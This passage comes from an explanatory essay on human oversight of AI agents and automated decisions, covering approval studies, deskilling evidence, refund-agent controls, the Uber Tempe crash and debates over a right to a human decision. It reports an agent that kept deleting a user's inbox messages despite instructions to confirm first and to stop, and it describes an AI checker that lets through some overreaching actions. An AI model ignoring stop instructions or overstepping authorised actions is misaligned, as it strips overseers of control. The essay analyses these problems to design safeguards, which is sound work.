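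The contents of the prompt also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

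Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

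Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. In a real office, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe, so reviewers would probably be less alert.

#### How habits change with experience

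Anthropic also analysed how people use Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so both changes are consistent with people moving from in the loop to on the loop. They don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted in The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate doubled. Like the 93% approval rate,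 that fall could reflect inattention or better work by the agent.

### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The study compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

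The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could have lowered both rates.

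*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
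| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small lasting loss, but not with one as large as in Poland. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase and because two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

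Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it closer to a lapse of attention than a lost skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a third study reassuring. In that study, detection without AI held up over three years, though general improvement could again have masked a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

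The doctors in these studies still carried out every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out to them. An employee whose agent handles refunds from start to finish gets much less practice, so they could lose more skill. The studies also did not test whether people became worse at supervising. Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and the case for protecting skills rests on how little it takes to protect them.

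### Controls for the refund agent

How much an agent may do alone is a design choice, separate from how capable it is, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and the agent takes six steps on each. Asking about every step would produce 6,000 prompts. The shop can instead divide the actions by cost and by how easily it can reverse them:

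| What the agent tries to do | Control |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or draft a reply | A log, but no approval |
| Refund up to $100 to the card the customer used | A two-hour hold, then payment; one refund per order |
| Refund more, pay into another account or refuse a request | A person approves first |
| Edit order records or change the refund policy | The agent has no access |

If 50 requests a day need approval and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews take five hours. Spending six minutes on each of the 1,000 requests would take 100 hours a day and require about 17 reviewers.

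**Limits.** The payment system has to enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The shop also needs a limit on the total, like the ones trading firms use. If the other 950 refunds average $30, they come to $28,500 a day, and the payment system could stop paying them at $35,000. Otherwise, an agent that misread the policy and paid $100 to all 950 customers would cost the shop $95,000.

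The one-refund rule stops the agent from avoiding the $100 threshold by splitting a $240 refund into three. A manager should set rules like these in advance, because Yan's participants mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask".

**Undo.** The two-hour hold lets an employee cancel a payment, which is much easier than recovering one. The email to the customer should wait as well, because nobody can unsend it. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear to users which actions they can reverse. A prompt could state, for example, that the shop can't recall a transfer once the bank has sent it.

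The summaries in Hossain and colleagues' design quote the user's original limits, give the exact action, state its combined effect and link each claim to a record. For a refund, the reviewer might read: "The policy allows one refund per order. The agent's proposed refund would send $240 to a bank account the customer added today. The shop already refunded this order on 3 March." She can open the earlier refund with one click. The facts should come from the payment system's records, since an agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

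Even a good summary can miss a long chain of events. When a violation depended on how several steps were linked, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether they had the summary or the plain log.

### Letting another AI check first

A second AI can review every action without its attention lapsing. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a separate model checks whether each potentially risky action goes beyond what the user authorised. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. When it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person to step in.

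Anthropic tested this checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. People had caught all 52, so the test doesn't measure how well the checker catches overreach that nobody notices. Anthropic says the mode is no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. The checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better.

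Suppose a similar checker reviews 10,000 refunds, of which 20 break the shop's policy, and sends everything it flags to an employee. If its error rates matched Anthropic's, it would flag about 17 of the 20, along with 40 valid refunds. The employee would read about 57 cases, nearly a third of them real violations, instead of searching through all 10,000.

She could still approve the bad ones. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI reviewed the actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to a person. People approved 46% of them. If the shop's employee approved flagged refunds at the same rate, about eight of the 17 would go through. The three that the checker missed would too, so more than half of the bad refunds would reach customers. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally. Including the checker's reason in the prompt might help her catch more bad refunds, though it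 could also make her reject sound ones without looking.

For clear violations, it may be safer to let the checker block the action. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where data came from, caught 89% of violations in tests. When it could block actions, one agent completed 5% of unsafe actions, down from 43%.

People still need to handle the questions that are hardest for the checker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A customer who writes "just sort it out" may or may not have agreed to store credit instead of cash, and someone at the shop has to decide what the agent may assume. Employees also have to check a random sample of the refunds the checker passed, because a checker built on the same model as the agent may misread the policy in the same way and fail to flag the error.

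### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to protect attention and skill, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and regular work without AI. They took most of these from earlier research and haven't tested them together on people who supervise agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares working without AI to flying without autopilot, and argues that employers should require unaided work rather than leave it to individuals.

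The refund shop could employ two reviewers, each with six hours a day for cases. Their 12 hours might go like this:

| Work | Cases a day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approving costly refunds and refusals | 50 | 5 |
| Checking a random sample of automatic refunds | 20 | 2 |
| Handling requests from start to finish without the agent | 10 | 2 |
| Flagged cases, calls to customers and reporting faults | Varies | 3 |

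The reviewers can swap tasks halfway through the day so that neither spends six hours approving. The ten unaided requests should be selected at random and include some difficult ones, because easy cases wouldn't preserve the skill that reviewers need when the agent fails. New employees should spend their first weeks on unaided work, since they don't yet have the skill to maintain.

Managers can also use these requests to check whether reviewers are losing skill, provided the shop starts measuring before it introduces the agent. If reviewers get 95% of unaided cases right at first, reliably detecting a fall to 90% takes about 430 cases before and 430 after. At ten cases a day, each set takes roughly nine weeks. Managers should pool the results, because one reviewer's figures would vary too much by chance.

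Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. A reviewer who knows managers are timing her can leave a file open for six minutes without reading it. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, and if both reviewers start missing them late in the afternoon, the shop can shorten the shift.

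## Choosing which human roles to keep

Rotation, planted errors and unaided work all help reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. If software becomes better than people at catching them, an organisation will need some other reason to keep a person involved, and several possible reasons don't depend on the person's accuracy.

### Nine reasons to involve a person

Laws that require a human in the loop rarely state what the person is supposed to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a lawmaker might have for requiring one.

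| Role | What the person needs | When a machine could do it better | How it becomes token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors, bias and bad fits with someone's circumstances | Information the software lacks; power to change the result | The data already contain that information | The reviewer approves everything |
| Keeping things running when the system fails | Practice, a warning and time to act | The failure takes seconds | The person gets control too late to use it |
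| Giving reasons | Knowledge of how the system reached the decision | A simple rule produced it, so software can print the exact reason | The person invents a plausible reason afterwards |
| Respecting dignity | Time to listen | People feel ashamed to ask another person | A stranger signs the letter |
| Bearing responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | Never, though good logs help show who decided what | The person takes the blame for other people's choices |
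| Standing in, as proof that somebody has done something | Only to be there | Performance isn't the point | It is token unless the person also does something else |
| Slowing things down | A pace slower than the software's | A timer or a weekly cap is cheaper and more predictable | The person clicks through |
| Keeping a job | A wage | The machine may do the work better, but the job is the point | The employer pays someone to watch a screen |
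| Linking people to the system | Knowledge of the software and of the person asking | People can use the software easily themselves | The clerk can only repeat what is on the screen |

Even software that works as intended can be a bad fit for someone's circumstances. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate.

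What a person needs depends on the role. Someone who only explains a decision needs to know how the system made it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If a law requires "human involvement" without naming a role, an agency can comply by choosing the cheapest one.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify the human's role or require designers to do so. If an automated truck must carry a driver, everyone should know whether the driver is there to correct the software, to preserve a job or to take the blame. They suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that define the role well and penalties for those that misdescribe it. Lighter scrutiny should also depend on test results, since defining a role well is much easier than making it work in practice.

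Professions often defend their jobs by arguing that people are needed to catch mistakes, and sometimes that is true. But if their real concern is keeping the jobs, saying so lets the public weigh those jobs against alternatives, such as better software and fewer staff.

### The driver in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph along a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

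The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. They had also designed it not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to do that.

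The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

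Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg throughout those 5.6 seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data showed no interaction with it around that time. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

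Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each car. It cut this to one to run more cars, reasoning that the new tablet made the second person's work simple enough for the driver to do. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. Uber had caught 18 drivers using their phones in the previous year.

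| What might have prevented the death | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez |
| Software that expected people to cross anywhere | Uber's engineers |
| Working emergency brakes | Uber and Volvo |
| A second person in the car | Uber's managers |
| Checks on whether drivers were watching | Uber's supervisors |
| Stricter conditions for testing on public roads | Arizona's government |

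Within days of the collision, the police chief in Tempe suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that prosecutors might charge the driver. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quoted the board's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but Uber faced no criminal charges. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

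*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this crash as an example. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish argues that this is more than scapegoating, because the system's design puts the operator in that position. A company can say its software worked as intended and needed only an attentive driver, even though people are bad at staying attentive while software drives.

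Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned. The public also didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, within days television stations were showing video of Vasquez looking down.

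Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its full findings, which make Vasquez look worse because she chose to stream a show. But one person's bad choice should not have been enough to kill someone, and Uber had removed most of the other safeguards. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but not all the criminal punishment.

### Why responsibility should not exceed control

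Blaming people for harm they couldn't have prevented is unfair and does little to prevent the next accident. When a driver takes the blame, her company has less reason to pay for safeguards she can't add herself, such as a camera that alerts distracted drivers. Similarly, the travel company left out a worthwhile check because its customers bore most of the cost of mistakes.

People should therefore be held responsible only for what they can realistically control. Vasquez had a clear view and could have braked in the last six seconds, but few people would have watched the road every second over months of night shifts alone in a car that nearly always drove well. The driver is responsible for making a reasonable effort, but the lapses that even reasonable people will have are the responsibility of whoever designed the job.

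The blame taken off the driver must also go to someone else, or nobody will be accountable. The people who controlled the brakes, the staffing and the checks should answer for them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar argument about the law, observing that failures are often outside the human's control and that British and EU rules focus on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

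Before anything goes wrong, an organisation should write down what information, time and power an employee has to prevent each error it would blame on them. If any of the three is missing, it should list a manager as responsible for that error until the employee has it. Passi and Singh similarly recommend assigning oversight of AI agents only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise for it. US railway regulations already put part of the burden on designers by requiring systems that stop trains automatically to give the operator adequate warning and not encourage over-reliance.

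### Which roles would survive better software

Correcting errors is the role most at risk. A reviewer improves a system only when the mistakes she fixes outnumber those she introduces:

e × d > (1 − e) × m

The letters mean the same as in the formula for override rates: e is the software's error rate, d the share of errors she corrects, and m the share of right decisions she spoils. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils 1% of the right ones. For every 10,000 decisions:

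| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The same reviewer who removes 41% of the errors from poor software more than doubles the errors of very good software. An agency could delay the point at which her review does more harm than good by letting her change decisions only in the claimant's favour, so that her mistakes cost the agency money but don't take away anyone's benefit. She can also telephone people, but this advantage may not last, because software can ask questions too.

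Whether to keep a person for emergency takeovers also depends on who performs better. A second automatic system may do better than a person, as Volvo's automatic braking probably would have in the Tempe crash. A person is still useful if one fault could disable both automatic systems, provided they have kept the skill to take over. People can also be used to slow decisions down, but a timer can do that equally well.

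Bearing responsibility remains a human role even when software is very accurate, because software can't apologise, lose its job or go to prison. But if software decides nearly everything correctly and an employee merely signs, the employee has little control and so should carry little responsibility. Most of it belongs to the people who chose the system and set its limits, however good the software becomes.

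People should decide what counts as an error, however accurate AI is. For example, a benefit's earnings rule might treat two paydays in one month as a higher income, and whether it should is a choice about what the benefit is for. AI could argue for either answer, but somebody with a mandate from the public has to choose.

Some people want human judges even if software could judge as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose argument is discussed in a Jotwell review, favour "role-reversible" judgement, in which whoever applies the law is also subject to it. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, but software could not. This is a good reason to keep human judges in criminal trials, and France already bans automated decisions in its courts. It is a weaker reason to keep human officials deciding routine benefits claims, since a well-paid official is very unlikely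 ever to make one.

### What a society could design for

#### A right to a human decision

Supporters of this right point to people like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more generally that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that relying on what a computer can count changes the decision itself, as when a school that judges teachers by test scores changes what it means to be a good teacher.

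Solove and Matsumi add that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. If so, a meaningful right would require a person to decide from the start, which costs much more than adding a reviewer at the end.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the main arguments for the right and rejects each as a general justification.

The first is accuracy. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replies that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

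The second argument is that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq replies that most criminal defendants let a lawyer speak for them, and nobody thinks this makes the trial unfair. This reply is less convincing, because the lawyer is still trying to persuade a person. Huq concedes that he has no complete answer to someone who believes a government is legitimate only if people take part personally.

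The third argument is that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual. Huq points out that software can use facts about an individual, and that officials often rely on generalisations. But he accepts a narrower version of the argument. Suppose 90 of every 100 claimants with a certain pattern in their records have committed fraud. Software that penalised all 100 would be right 90% of the time, but the ten honest people would gain nothing by being honest. Such statistics may be good enough for a prediction used to decide whom to investigate, but they are a poor basis for punishing someone for a past act.

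Huq thinks this exception matters little because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. It matters more once simpler software is included, because MiDAS determined that people had committed fraud and Robodebt determined what they had earned years before. But the exception supports a right to individual evidence more than a right to a human decision. Weekly pay records would have helped in both cases, whether a person or software read them.

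The last argument for keeping human roles is that they limit government power. Machine decisions make it easy for a government to act against many people at once, while needing staff slows it down. Huq agrees that slowing a government down is sometimes desirable, but doubts that individuals using their rights one at a time can restrain a powerful state.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's normal performance standards. It should also respect privacy, equality and fair procedure, though he leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

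A claimant would find such a right hard to use. She can tell whether a person spoke to her, but not whether the software meets a statistical standard, and hiring an expert to test it would cost far more than her $700. Huq explains that studies of bail software show different measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at the same time, so someone also has to decide which inequality to accept in "well-calibrated" software. The right would work better if a public auditor enforced it on everyone's behalf.

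Huq's account of the limits on machine decisions is also dated. He wrote that machine learning couldn't handle causal or moral questions, but language models now write competent arguments about both. The case for keeping a human role therefore depends less on the technical limits he relied on and more on who has the authority to decide.

#### People as rule-setters and auditors only

If software makes every individual decision, people can concentrate on the rules and on checking the results. Correcting a rule helps far more claimants than correcting a single case, and nobody has to watch a screen for rare errors.

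Auditors look for patterns, so they may miss people whose circumstances are too unusual to form one. An agency without caseworkers also loses the staff who notice that a rule isn't working, and the job in which future auditors would have learned how claims go wrong.

A more serious objection is that a government with no caseworkers can carry out an unjust rule without anyone's cooperation. Staff can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist, though they don't always do so. Many Dutch officials went on demanding repayments for years, but some gave warnings. With full automation, those warnings would have had to come from outside.

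#### Automation first, with a strong appeal

When people are kept to hear appeals, software makes the decisions, and anyone who disagrees can reach a person with the power to reverse them. Most people get a quick answer, and reviewers spend their time on disputed cases. The weakness is that appealing is often hardest for the people who most need to do it.

Appeals can even increase the number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes this argument using the example of wealthy parents who contest correct low grades. Suppose software grades 1,000 students and gets 50 wrong, 25 too high and 25 too low. Ten of the students with wrongly low grades appeal and win. Another 40 students, whose low grades were correct, also win because their parents argue well. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 80, and most of the raised grades go to students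 whose families needed the help least.

Improving appeals is better than abolishing them, which would leave those ten students with the wrong grade. Examiners could re-mark papers without knowing who had appealed. A school could also re-mark a random sample, which would find errors in the grades of students whose parents never write.

#### Human contact for its own sake

Some people want to talk to a person even if it won't change the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient she has cancer does something valuable, even if software made the diagnosis. On this view, an agency should keep people to listen and explain, whether or not they improve its decisions.

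Conversations about cut or stopped payments can cost little compared with the total an agency pays out. In the staffing example, each reviewer cost $1,500 a week for 30 hours of work on files, or $50 an hour. Suppose an agency pays 200,000 people $700 a month and cuts or stops 30,000 payments a year. At $50 an hour, a half-hour conversation about each case would cost $750,000 a year, less than 0.05% of the $1.68 billion the agency pays out.

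Human contact can also become a substitute for help. A friendly employee who can't help may frustrate callers more than a machine would, and may discourage them from appealing because they feel heard. The employee should say plainly that she can't change the decision, then connect the caller to someone who can.

Not everyone wants to deal with a person. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find software easier, and cites users of a therapy chatbot who felt it didn't judge them. An agency can offer both software and human staff and let people choose.

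#### Work as the control of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare this to industrialisation, when machines took over much physical labour and more people worked running them. By "control" they mean much more than approving outputs, and a large part of the work would be deciding exactly what the AI should do. Companies would have a reason to pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

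This is the most hopeful position for anyone worried about jobs, but it leaves open how many there would be. In the refund example, reading all 1,000 requests a day would take about 17 people, while controlling the agent takes two. The shop would need more than eight times as many requests to employ all 17 in control work. Software can also take over some of the control work, as AI checkers already do.

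Different decisions call for different human roles. A trading firm has little reason to provide human contact for each order, and Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile has no claim to dignity. When an agency takes away someone's income, there is a good case for combining evidence about that person, an auditor who can enforce a standard, an appeal to someone with the power to change the decision, and a person to talk to.

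### Who would pay, and who would want the work

A public agency pays its reviewers with taxpayers' money, and a company usually passes the cost of its reviewers on to customers through higher prices. If the law requires human review but the agency doesn't hire enough reviewers, claimants have to wait longer.

It is harder to decide whether to keep people mainly for the sake of their jobs. If automated trucks became safer than human drivers, a law that kept the drivers at the wheel would protect their wages, but it would also make shipping more expensive and cause extra crashes, endangering other road users. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, replies that meaningful work matters to people's self-respect and their communities, and that workers keep the economy going by spending their wages. Both are good reasons to protect workers, but a government could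 do that by funding retraining or an income, without keeping more dangerous trucks on the road.

People who campaign to keep their roles tend to have interesting ones. Doctors' associations, lawyers and fighter pilots have argued that AI should assist them, not replace them. Their jobs involve judgement, status and often contact with other people. Many doctors are burning out, and some hope that AI will leave them more time with patients.

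Vasquez, by contrast, drove the same loop repeatedly at night, with nobody to talk to and little to do unless something went wrong. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two. Uber made these changes for safety, but they also improved the job. An organisation that can't fill a monitoring post, or keeps losing the people in it, should take that as a sign that the job is badly designed.

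Such work is even less attractive if workers are liable when the software fails. Employers who impose this liability should expect to pay more or to hire people who have no better option.

### What people say they want

The survey evidence is limited and mostly old. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Virtual care can still involve a human doctor, so this is better evidence that people value in-person contact than that they object to machine decisions.

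A 2021 study by Martin and Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, tested the question more directly and found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. They cared far more, however, about whether the organisation had collected the data for that decision or got it from a company that gathers data from many sources. Having a person at the end of the process may therefore reassure people less than using better data. But the study measured only what people thought of a decision, and a human who merely seems to be in charge could improve their opinion without making the decision fairer.

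People also tend to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a computer's, and many say which they prefer without knowing how often either is wrong. Their views may change as they use AI more. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually stop demanding human decisions and start demanding AI ones.

An agency could learn more by asking its own claimants to choose between realistic options. It might ask whether they would prefer a caseworker who decides in three weeks and gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, or software that decides today, gets 2 in 100 wrong, and comes with a phone number for someone who can reverse the decision. It should survey people whose payments it has wrongly stopped separately, because they know what it is like to need a decision reversed.
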